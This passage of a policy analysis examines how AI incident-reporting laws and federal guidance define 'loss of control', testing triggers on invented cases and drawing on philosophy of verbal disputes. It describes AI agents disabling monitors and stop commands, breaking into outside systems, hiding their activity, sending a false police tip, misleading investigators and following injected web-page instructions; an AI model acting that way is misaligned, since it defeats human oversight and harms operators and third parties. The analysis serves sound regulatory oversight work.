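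OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

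## Proposals to redraw the incident trigger, September to December 2026

California officials had concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. From September 2026, state officials, researchers and federal agencies proposed wider definitions that would cover such events even when they injure nobody. Each proposal needs a way to separate the events that matter from the many harmless things agents do without instructions.

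### California's order and the November report

On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws by 16 November. The preamble to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat security protocols. Newsom asked, among other things, how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as an example.

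SB 53's clause on loss of control applies only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. The Legislature could probably cover the attack by deleting that condition, but the condition also keeps the clause narrow. Without it, the clause's scope would depend on the phrase "loss of control", which the law does not define.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the change as "Expand safety incident reporting". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. Neither account specifies which events would become reportable. The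 expansion presumably includes some losses of control that cause no injury, since Newsom had asked for that.

The shorter deadline would make less difference than it seems if it still runs from discovery. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company notes that Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. If the tip had been reportable, the shorter deadline would have moved the last day to report it from 87 days after it was sent to 74.

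SB 53 doesn't define "discover", so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to define it themselves. In the earlier example of a warehouse agent that broke a worker's arm, the possible dates of discovery were up to 17 days apart, more than eight times the length of the proposed deadline.

The report would also make loss of control a trigger for emergency shutdowns. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. A needless incident report takes a company some hours of work, while a needless shutdown could cost it millions of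 dollars. The Legislature may therefore want to define "loss of control" broadly for reports and narrowly for shutdowns.

These proposals bind no one until the Legislature acts. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to help put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers, wants Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A special session could be faster than the ordinary process because its bills normally take effect on the 91st day after the session ends. Senator Wiener, who has won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

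### Near misses and unfinished models

GovAI published its proposals on the same day as Newsom's order. Two of its seven recommendations would change what counts as a reportable incident. One would add near misses, and the other would add incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

The second recommendation would matter most in Europe, where lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests. California's law has a smaller gap. It doesn't generally exempt tests or internal use, but its reporting duty covers only incidents involving a developer's frontier models, and a model becomes one only when its training exceeds 10^26 operations. If an agent escaped and injured someone when a training run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations was 40% complete, the run would have used 8 × 10^25 operations. The developer could then argue that it had no frontier model yet, even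 though starting the run had already made it a frontier developer.

GovAI argues that current duties have important gaps because the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. This is good evidence that voluntary disclosure and outside detection played a large part in revealing the incidents. It is weaker evidence that companies filed no mandatory reports, because an authority may hold reports that it hasn't published. By 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send legislators its first yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

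### The federal definition of a control incident

In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. But a task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, and Random Lengths News had noted in September that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

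On 16 October, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more exact definition as part of ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. They call the event an "SI control incident" because an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

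A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must define the agent's task or keep humans in charge, and they can be "explicit or implicit". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists some of the agencies' examples, such as moving physical equipment without authorisation, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

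Under the federal definition, a control incident doesn't have to harm anyone, and its effects can stay inside the developer's own network. The agencies define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. If an agent disables its monitor and an engineer stops it before it does any damage, that is a near miss under a law that defines incidents by harm, but already an incident under the federal definition. A federal near miss would come earlier, for example when an agent finds a way to disable its monitor but doesn't use it. A legislature that adds "near misses" to its law without defining the term could therefore mean either.

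"Uninstructed" excludes actions directed by the operator or by "any adversarial source". If a criminal hides an instruction on a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends him a company's customer files, the agencies treat the agent as instructed and don't count this as a control incident. Hoefer defends the distinction, arguing that an agent that someone has tricked is different from one that crosses a boundary by itself. The TechRadar article calls it a blind spot, because the company loses its files either way.

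The exclusion makes sense for studying how agents misbehave, but less sense for a law meant to warn the public. It also requires the operator to find out why an agent acted, which could be difficult in a group of agents that exchange messages. If one agent tells another how to escape, and the first counts as an adversarial source, then the second was "instructed", so only the first caused a control incident.

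The agencies ask companies to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on responding to incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

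### Incidents caused by smaller and open models

A wider definition of an incident wouldn't help if the law still covered only frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026) make this point about New York's RAISE Act in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026 in which publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. This worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If criminals used such a worm to shut down a hospital, SB 53 wouldn't require the model's developer to report it unless training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

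Matias and Zhang would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which it works. They also want reporting duties to extend along the supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what other people do with it.

These criteria would work badly for defining frontier models, since a developer can't know before training how others will use its model. That matters less for an incident trigger, which applies after the incident. A legislature could keep compute thresholds for duties such as safety plans and drop them for incident reports.

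It would then have to decide who must report. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. A duty on everyone who runs an agent would cover hobbyists who have never heard of the law. Limiting the duty to companies that sell or use agents commercially would be more manageable, but would miss a worm that a student released by accident.

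Accounts of California's November report differ on its scope. The Governor's office refers to standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. This difference could also affect incident reporting.

### Three triggers tested on five events

Suppose a legislature wants to know when AI agents act outside what their developers or users have authorised and can stop, and is considering three triggers:

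- **Realised harm.** An agent's action has caused a death, a bodily injury or at least $1 million in damage.
- **Unauthorised effect.** An agent has done something on a third party's computer system that its developer or user had not authorised.
- **Plausible severity.** An agent's action caused, or could plausibly have caused, a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in damage.

The table applies them to five invented events.

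| Event | Does the purpose need a report? | Realised harm | Unauthorised effect | Plausible severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In a test, an agent switches off its monitor and its stop command; an engineer happens to notice | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2. An agent uses a stolen password to enter a clinic's server and reads the appointment list | Yes | No | Yes | Disputable |
| 3. An agent that should practise on a copy of a library's website signs up for the real newsletter | No | No | Yes | No |
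| 4. An agent with permission to run a bakery's oven overheats it, and the fire injures a worker | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. An agent breaks into a water company and stops its pumps; a hospital patient dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **What the developer must know** | | Who suffered harm, and whether the agent caused it | Whose system it was, and what the agent had permission to do | What could have happened next |

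The realised-harm test misses the first two events and wrongly includes the bakery fire, which shows a bad decision by the agent but no loss of control. The unauthorised-effects test misses the disabled monitor and wrongly includes the newsletter. The plausible-severity test needlessly includes the bakery fire and might miss the clinic.

But plausible severity also requires the hardest judgement. To classify the clinic case, the developer has to estimate what the agent could have done from that server. Suppose an engineer estimates a 10% chance that it would have reached the medication records, a 5% chance that it would then have changed a dose, and a 20% chance that no nurse would have noticed. The chance of serious harm is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 1,000. A colleague who doubles each estimate gets 8 in 1,000. Neither can check the estimates without knowing how the clinic's network is arranged,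 and the law doesn't specify whether either result is "plausible". Investigators of aircraft near-accidents face a similar question.

"Unauthorised" also needs a careful definition, because permission can come from the agent's operator or the system's owner. If only the library's permission mattered, the newsletter event would be excluded, because the newsletter is open to anyone. But the false tip to the Philadelphia police might also be excluded, since anyone can send the police a tip.

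A combination does better than any of the three alone. If the law covered unauthorised effects and also any case in which an agent disables a control without permission, it would catch events 1, 2 and 5. It would wrongly cover only the newsletter, for which someone would have to file a short form. Developers can often check both conditions in their logs. The combination would also have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

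This trigger wouldn't cover every case a legislature might want to know about. If a model gives a terrorist expert-level instructions for a nerve agent and the police arrest him before he makes it, no AI agent has entered anyone's system or disabled a control. A legislature that wants reports of such cases needs a separate clause on misuse, which would probably have to rely on how severe the harm could plausibly have been.

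### Taking "loss of control" apart

The combination avoids the phrase "loss of control", but Newsom's order and many existing documents use it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds the phrase in SB 53, in a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, in the EU's Code of Practice and in AI companies' own safety policies. Apollo Research says policymakers still lack a shared idea of what the phrase means in practice.

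A drafter could replace the phrase with four elements that people can observe. Each removes some doubt but still has borderline cases.

| Element | Evidence | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: what could the agent do with permission? | Written instructions, account permissions | An agent told to free up disk space deletes the only backups |
| Action: what did it do beyond that? | Logs that the agent can't edit | Fifty agents each copy 2% of a secret file |
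| Ability to stop it: could anyone have stopped it in time? | Shutdown tests, alerts, time until it stopped | The stop command works, but nobody notices the problem for 72 days |
| Effect outside the test: what did it reach? | Network records, complaints from outsiders | The agent enters a contractor's computer that other clients also use |

An agent's authority is easier to check if someone writes it down first. The federal practices ask operators to define the security boundaries and permitted actions for each agent. But if only written limits counted, a company could avoid reports by telling its agents to complete a task by any means available. The federal definition prevents this by including implicit policies, which reintroduces a vague term. Most people would say the agent in the backup example broke an implicit rule, but its operator might say it did what he asked.

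Evidence of an agent's actions should come from a source other than the agent. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable method for preventing this. The TechRadar article recommends treating what an agent says about itself as an unverified claim, and keeping logs where the agent can't access them.

Someone has to notice a problem with an agent before they can give the command to stop it. California's November report would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut down a model in an emergency. A successful demonstration would show that the command works, but not that anyone would use it in time. Several developers in the 2026 incidents could probably have stopped their agents at once if they had noticed the problem. Whether they had lost control depends on whether control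 requires knowing what the agent is doing. A statute could settle this with a time limit, for example by treating control as lost if an agent continues to act without authority for more than an hour, whether or not anyone has noticed.

The legislature must also decide which elements to require. Suppose a developer finds 400 runs in a year in which an agent exceeded its authority. In 60 of them the action was significant, in 15 of those it affected an outsider, and in three of those an engineer's first attempt to stop the agent failed. A law that covers every excess of authority would produce 400 reports. The federal definition, which doesn't require an outside effect or a failed attempt to stop the agent, would produce about 60. A law that requires all four elements would produce three.

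None of these versions covers a gradual loss of control. An interviewee in the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* says the most dangerous scenario is a loss of control too gradual for people to notice in time. Suppose a company's staff first approve each of an AI agent's purchases, then approve them in weekly batches, and finally let them go through by default. Two years later, nobody at the company knows how to buy supplies without the agent. The staff authorised every step, so there is no date on which an incident happened. An incident trigger therefore can't reveal this dependence, though regular reports on how much a company relies on its agents might.

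### Burden, trivial reports and self-incrimination

Companies may object that a wider trigger would take too much work. Finding incidents would probably take more work than writing the reports. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs to find three breaches, which would have taken a person about 11,700 hours at five minutes per run. Software can do much of this, and a company that runs dangerous tests has good reasons to review the results anyway. The objection is more serious for small companies, which may have no security team. Matias and Zhang propose shared infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

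A 48-hour deadline adds to the burden if the report has to be complete. The law could require only a few facts at first, such as what the agent did, whose system it affected and whether it has stopped, and let the developer explain the cause later.

Some triggers are more likely than others to produce trivial reports. In December 2025, the OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents classified a proposal to allow tests of self-driving trucks on California's highways as a hazard, because such trucks could plausibly cause accidents (OECD, *California Moves to Lift Ban on Self-Driving Truck Testing*, 2025). If a cautious company lawyer applied a test of plausible harm in the same way, almost any product launch could become reportable. A statute can avoid this by requiring that an AI system has actually done something.

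A trigger based on unauthorised effects would probably produce a manageable number of reports. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and its author thinks the true number is above 80. Even 80 cases in four months would be 20 a month, and only about half reached an outside party. This count can't show how many cases the companies never noticed.

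Hoefer adds that collecting reports of minor events can show what nearly fails repeatedly and which safeguards work. That benefit doesn't require a separate report on each event within 48 hours. A developer could promptly report events with outside effects and put the rest in a monthly list. In the example with 400 runs, 15 would need a prompt report and the other 385 would add about 32 lines a month to the list. The authority would still need staff to read the list. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, counts sorting incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

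The objection from self-incrimination is harder to answer. In a candid report, a company may explain what failed, when it found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Under US law, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not companies, so a company can't rely on it to refuse to report, though it may still have a strong financial reason to stay silent.

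Suppose an AI agent breaks into a firm that would win $20 million from the agent's developer if it knew who was responsible. If the developer reports the break-in, the firm finds out. If the developer says nothing, there is a 30% chance that the firm finds out anyway, in which case the developer also pays SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Silence therefore costs an average of $6.3 million (0.3 × $21 million), compared with $20 million for reporting. The penalty would have to be about $47 million to make silence as expensive as reporting.

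GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. A safe harbour could stop anyone from using the report as evidence, or it could stop the state from punishing a company for an event it promptly reported. The second kind gives a company more reason to report, but might prevent a lawsuit like the one California brought against OpenAI.

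If the authority kept the report secret from the firm, reporting would cost the developer 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, slightly less than staying silent. But the firm wouldn't know that it had to change its passwords and check its files. The law could require the developer to tell the firm what the agent did and when, while keeping the analysis of the cause confidential. The firm would then know whom to sue, and the developer would again face most of the $20 million claim. A safe harbour could remove the developer's incentive to stay silent only by also limiting what victims can recover.

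## Disagreements that a definition does not settle

Suppose a law requires developers to report any event in which their AI agent causes "serious harm to patients". A clinic's AI booking agent cancels 300 appointments without permission, and the patients wait an average of nine extra days. The developer doesn't file a report. People who accept the law's wording can still disagree about whether the developer should have filed one.

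### Four arguments about one event

The clinic and the developer may disagree about what happened. The clinic might blame the agent, while the developer thinks a clerk uploaded the wrong calendar and the agent only followed it.

Even when people agree on the facts, a case may be borderline. A day's delay to a routine check-up clearly isn't serious, and a delay that lets a tumour spread clearly is. But when a delay leaves a patient in pain from a bad hip for six more weeks, two doctors who know everything about her case could disagree about whether it was serious.

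Lawyers may also disagree about what "serious" should mean in this law. One might judge seriousness by the effect on the worst-affected patient, and another by the total delay across all 300 patients, which is 2,700 days.

Finally, people may disagree about which harms the law should address. For example, a patients' group might want the regulator to investigate delays, while an official might want the regulator's 12 inspectors to focus on deaths and injuries.

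| Subject of the dispute | How to recognise it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and causes | Complete records and a reliable account of the causes would bring the two sides together | Evidence |
| A borderline case | The two sides agree on the facts, the sense of the word and the clear cases, but still differ | A ruling by someone with authority |
| What the term ought to mean | The two sides would stop if the legislature stated which sense it intended | A clearer text |
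| Which harms deserve attention | The two sides would accept that statement and then campaign for different laws | A political choice, which the losers may try to reverse |

Many real disputes are only partly about facts. In the argument over whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, complete logs could show whether the agents hid their activity, but not whether a risk had "materially" increased. It makes sense to look at the facts first because they can make the other questions unnecessary. If the clerk did upload the wrong calendar and the agent just followed it, the clinic and the developer may not need to decide what "serious" means.

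### Arguing about a word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. He uses William James's example of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, right side, back and left side. People who disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

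Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and looking for something the two sides can still disagree about. People who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can still disagree, without using that word, about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, so their dispute isn't only verbal. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to dispute once the word "planet" is banned.

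The lawyers in the clinic's case could replace "serious" with "serious for one patient" and "serious in total". They might then agree that the cancellations were serious in total but not for any one patient. That would end many arguments, but here the duty to report depends on which sense the law uses. Chalmers accepts that words matter in such cases, and gives "marriage" and "murder" as examples. The lawyers can still learn from his method that collecting more logs won't settle their disagreement.

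Chalmers adds that people can also agree on the words while disagreeing about what they mean. Every member of a legislature might vote to make developers report "loss of control", with half thinking of agents that ignore a stop command and half of agents that nobody is watching. Their disagreement may not appear until the first incident. A committee could discover it earlier by describing possible events without using the phrase and asking members which ones they would want reported.

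On Chalmers's account, people disagree about a case because they disagree about a word. One objection is that they may disagree about the case first and define the word differently as a result. Chalmers says he doesn't know whether this objection is correct, and he offers his account as a guide to a familiar kind of dispute, not as a strict definition. The objection matters in law because a company may not want to report an event and then choose a definition of "serious" that excludes it. A clearer definition might only lead that company to contest a different word.

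Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, think that arguments about words are often worth having. In their example, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili and agree on how it tastes, but he calls it spicy and she says it isn't. Cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice, so the two are partly deciding what to do with the chili. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people argue about how to use a word by using it. They think people do the same when they argue about who counts as "rich" for tax purposes. People can argue about "serious" in a similar way, because calling an incident serious may oblige a company to report it and an authority to respond.

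Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over what a word should mean is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Simple examples support this. Two people can mean the same thing by "serious" and still disagree about what matters, and two clerks can negotiate over a folder's label without disagreeing about anything important. So it makes sense to separate arguments about meaning from arguments about which harms deserve attention, even though people often have both at once.

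*Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* raises another objection, that the account implies competent speakers are unaware of what they are saying. Oscar would probably insist that he was talking about the chili, not a word. This is less of a problem in legal disputes, where lawyers openly argue about what a word in a statute means.

### Words that people go on contesting

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, maintains that argument cannot settle how people should use certain concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, although each side has respectable reasons. As an example, he imagines a bowling game with no points or official judges. One team perfects its speed and another its aim, and each team's supporters call their team the champions because they think it plays best.

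For Gallie, an essentially contested concept describes a valued achievement with several parts, which people can rank in different orders. Changing circumstances can also alter what counts as the achievement in ways nobody can predict. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

A critic could reply that the supporters are confusing two concepts, fast bowling and straight bowling. Gallie answers that all the teams are trying to live up to the same original model of play, and that competing over the title may help them all play better. He accepts that the competition can do more harm than good. In law it often will, because people have to act before the argument is settled, as schools of art do not. A developer in California, for example, has 15 days to decide whether to report an incident.

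Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies the idea to medical professionalism. Two camps both trace their views to the physician William Osler, but they weigh goods such as doctors' autonomy and their accountability to the public differently. Bowker regards the ranking of these goods as a moral judgement, so the camps can disagree without either being wrong about the facts.

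Väyrynen, in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, objects that the main features on Gallie's list can appear in any word that combines several measurements, not only in words about values. Suppose a patient has mild pain all of Monday and a few short bursts of severe pain on Tuesday. People can disagree about which day was more painful because they weigh intensity and duration differently. Biologists can disagree in a similar way about what counts as a species.

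Väyrynen notes that people sometimes settle such questions by agreeing on a purpose. If the doctors' aim is to keep pain below a certain intensity, Tuesday's bursts matter more. The same approach could help with AI incidents. Suppose one incident causes a man to lose his leg and another locks 10,000 people out of their bank accounts for three days. An authority deciding where to send a medical investigator would treat the injury as more serious, while one deciding which computer systems need a backup would treat the bank failure as more serious.

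This works best for a law with one purpose. The EU's AI Act is meant to protect health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. An official who has time to investigate only one incident would still have to rank these aims.

### How "serious", "harm" and "frontier" differ

Disputes about "serious" mostly concern borderline cases and how to combine several measurements, such as how badly an incident hurt people, how many it hurt and for how long. Regulators can settle many of these disputes in advance by setting numerical thresholds, as US aviation regulators did when they classed any injury requiring more than 48 hours in hospital as serious.

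Disputes about "harm" are more often about whose losses the law should count. The word "material" in US securities law raises the same question. Companies must tell investors about a risk if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so harm to outsiders counts only if it becomes a financial risk for the company. Allmendinger and colleagues describe an incident, dated November 2024, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60% to 80%. Google's owner, Alphabet, didn't disclose that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident. Across all the incidents the researchers matched with filings, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to public information or democracy.

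These figures don't prove that companies considered the other risks and judged them immaterial, since the companies may not have thought of them. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that including such harms would require either companies to disclose risks to the public as well as to investors, or public authorities to hold companies to account for them. A clearer definition of "material" wouldn't settle whether to adopt this proposal, because someone who thinks the filings exist only to inform investors could accept their evidence and their account of what the word means and still reject it.

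Disputes about "frontier" are more often about facts, such as how much compute a company used, and about whether to define the word by compute, spending or ability. Chalmers's method works well here, because without the word "frontier" people can still ask which models would help a novice build a weapon, and tests can partly answer that. But the choice of measure can also depend on which harms someone cares about. A legislator worried about new and unknown dangers has reason to cover the largest training runs, while one worried about fraud has reason to cover cheap models that millions of people use.

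### What agreement scores measure

Researchers can test a definition by asking several people, or several AI models, to apply it separately to the same cases. They often report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 94% of cases and would agree on 25% by chance, kappa is 0.69 ÷ 0.75, or 0.92. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

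Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, classify their 9,001 incidents using written instructions. On 100 incidents, its labels agreed with a human coder's at a kappa of 0.92. A smaller model from the same company, Claude Sonnet 5.5, separately classified a tenth of the incidents. The table shows the range of scores between the two models over three runs.

| What the models had to identify | Kappa |
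|---|---|
| The type of harm, from a list of 24 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who suffered it: a person, a group, an organisation, society or nature | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where it arose: in the system's capabilities, its interaction with people or its wider effects on society | 0.73–0.80 |
| Who provided the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who deployed it | 0.66–0.84 |

These high scores suggest that coders with detailed instructions can sort incident records fairly consistently. The lowest score was for deployers, which matters because legal duties can depend on who deployed a system. In one case, the AI Incident Database listed both Meta and the hackers who had exploited its AI system as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues used the AI Act's definitions instead of the database's labels.

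But high agreement scores don't show that the categories are right. Two coders could reach a kappa of 1 with an arbitrary rule, such as calling an incident serious if it happened on a Tuesday. Two models from the same company may also agree because they make the same mistakes. The coders read the same records and had nothing to gain from their answers, whereas a developer and a victim often have different records and opposite interests.

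The coders also didn't rate how severe each incident was. Agreement on severity could be much lower, yet the percentage of matching ratings could still be high because serious incidents are rare. Suppose two officials review the same 1,000 events and each classify 50 as serious. They agree that 30 are serious and that 930 are not. That is 96% agreement, but kappa is only about 0.58, and the officials disagree about 40 of the 70 events that at least one of them considers serious.

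Low agreement doesn't always mean a category is badly written. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One scheme covers technical causes and another covers types of harm, and a researcher can use both. Sidhu and colleagues think conflicting legal definitions cause more trouble, because a legal definition determines what people have to do.

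### How precision moves a dispute

Replacing a vague word with a numerical threshold avoids arguments about what the word means, but people often then disagree about measurement. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and an outsider learns that a developer trained a model for 100 days on 25,000 processors, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the processors would have performed about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. If they averaged 45% of full speed, the total was about 9.7 × 10^25, just below the threshold. At 50%, it was about 1.08 × 10^26, just above it. A dispute about how many operations were performed is an improvement on one about a word's meaning if someone can inspect the developer's records.

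A law that covers only certain models can lead to arguments about which model did something. Suppose a frontier model chooses a company to break into and writes the plan, and a small model below the threshold sends the commands. A rule that attributes the break-in to the model that sent the commands is precise, but it exempts the developer of the model that chose the target. That developer could avoid the rule by having small models send all the commands. A rule that covered any model that "contributed" to the break-in would be harder to avoid, but "contributed" is vague.

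A damage threshold in dollars also requires a method for valuing the loss. If an agent deletes a laboratory's research data, the laboratory might have to spend $1.4 million to collect it again, even though it could have sold the data for only $300,000. The loss exceeds a $1 million threshold if it is measured by replacement cost, but not if it is measured by sale price. A drafter can specify replacement cost, but someone then has to estimate what repeating the experiments would cost.

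With a precise line, companies also know exactly where to stop. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut its compute by less than 6%, to 9.9 × 10^25. The slightly smaller model would probably be almost as dangerous, so a legislature that wanted reports on dangerous models would miss one.

Other tactics improve the figure without reducing the harm. If a law requires companies to report any outage longer than 30 minutes, a company could restore its service after 28 minutes, take it down again two minutes later and count two short outages. A rule that adds together outages with the same cause would discourage this, but the company could then argue that the causes were different.

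A regulator could look for an unusual number of cases just below a threshold. If companies usually train about three models in each band of 10^25 operations, and 12 fall in the last band below the line, the companies probably kept some of them there deliberately. The regulator couldn't tell which ones from the pattern alone, and with so few models the excess could also be chance. The regulator would also need figures for models that the law doesn't cover. A more practical remedy is to increase duties gradually, so that a company just above the line has little to gain by dropping below it.

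### Deciding despite disagreement

Legislators can't wait until everyone agrees, so they use several methods to decide doubtful cases. The table shows how six of them apply to the clinic's cancelled appointments.

| Device | What it could do in the clinic's case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption with rebuttal | Presume serious harm if more than 100 patients lose appointments, unless the developer shows otherwise | Fairness, if a small company can't afford to prove its case |
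| Illustrative examples | List a delayed cancer scan as serious, so that people can compare other delays with it | Certainty, for events unlike any example |
| Duty to report when in doubt | Require a report because the answer is unclear | Speed, because officials must read more reports |
| Agency guidance | Advise that any delay of more than 14 days counts | Certainty, because a court may disagree |
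| Delegated update | Let an agency add long delays to the legal definition for future cases | Certainty, because companies can't be sure that the rule will last |
| Court decision | Have a judge decide whether the developer should have reported | Speed, because a case can take years |

Presumptions, such as the EU's for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, work best in disputes over facts, because they determine who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. They are less useful when both sides know the facts but disagree about which harms matter.

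Examples help with borderline cases, but people can take a list too literally, as some countries did with ICAO's examples of serious aircraft incidents. If an AI law's list mentioned only cancer scans, a developer could argue that a delay to heart surgery isn't serious. The drafter can reduce this risk by explaining why each example counts and by adding examples of events that don't.

If companies must report when in doubt, nobody has to decide immediately whether an event meets the definition. The EU's medical device regulation requires a manufacturer that isn't sure whether it must report an incident to report it anyway. Suppose AI developers have 1,000 doubtful events a year, of which 20 matter. If they use their own judgement, they report 100 events, including 12 that matter. If they report all 1,000, officials learn about eight more important events but have 900 more reports to read.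 If each report takes two hours to read, officials spend 225 extra hours for each additional important event. A company can also avoid the duty by claiming that it had no doubt.

Too many reports can also make each one less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks to investors. These disclosures were associated with later breaches, but the association weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. Something similar may be happening with AI. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, and an investor can't use so common a disclosure to identify the companies most at risk. Incident reports describe events that have already happened, so they may lose less of their value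 than general warnings.

Agency guidance is a quick way to settle what a term means in practice, and officials can revise it as they learn from new cases. Companies still take some risk by relying on it, because a court may later consider a ten-day delay serious even if the developer followed the 14-day guideline.

Delegated updates are more certain because they change the law itself, but frequent updates make it harder to compare incidents over time, a problem that Sidhu and colleagues raise about classification schemes. Without updates, a scheme written before today's main type of AI model would put most current incidents under "other". An agency could classify incidents under both the old and new rules for a year, though this would take extra work. It may also be unfair for an unelected agency to decide which harms deserve attention, so a legislature may prefer to let the agency change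 the numbers in a definition but not the kinds of harm.

Courts can give a binding answer after hearing both sides, and that answer can guide later cases. But courts are slow, as the five-year insurance dispute over the World Trade Center showed. A court also can't rule on an event until someone brings a case, which is unlikely if only the developer knows about the event.

A late ruling can be unfair to a company that made a reasonable choice in a borderline case. The law could reduce this by requiring the company to file the report after the ruling but fining it only if no reasonable reading of the definition supported its decision not to report. Companies might then collect favourable legal opinions before deciding not to report. To discourage this, the law could require them to record their reasons and the relevant facts when they decide, and keep both for the regulator to inspect.
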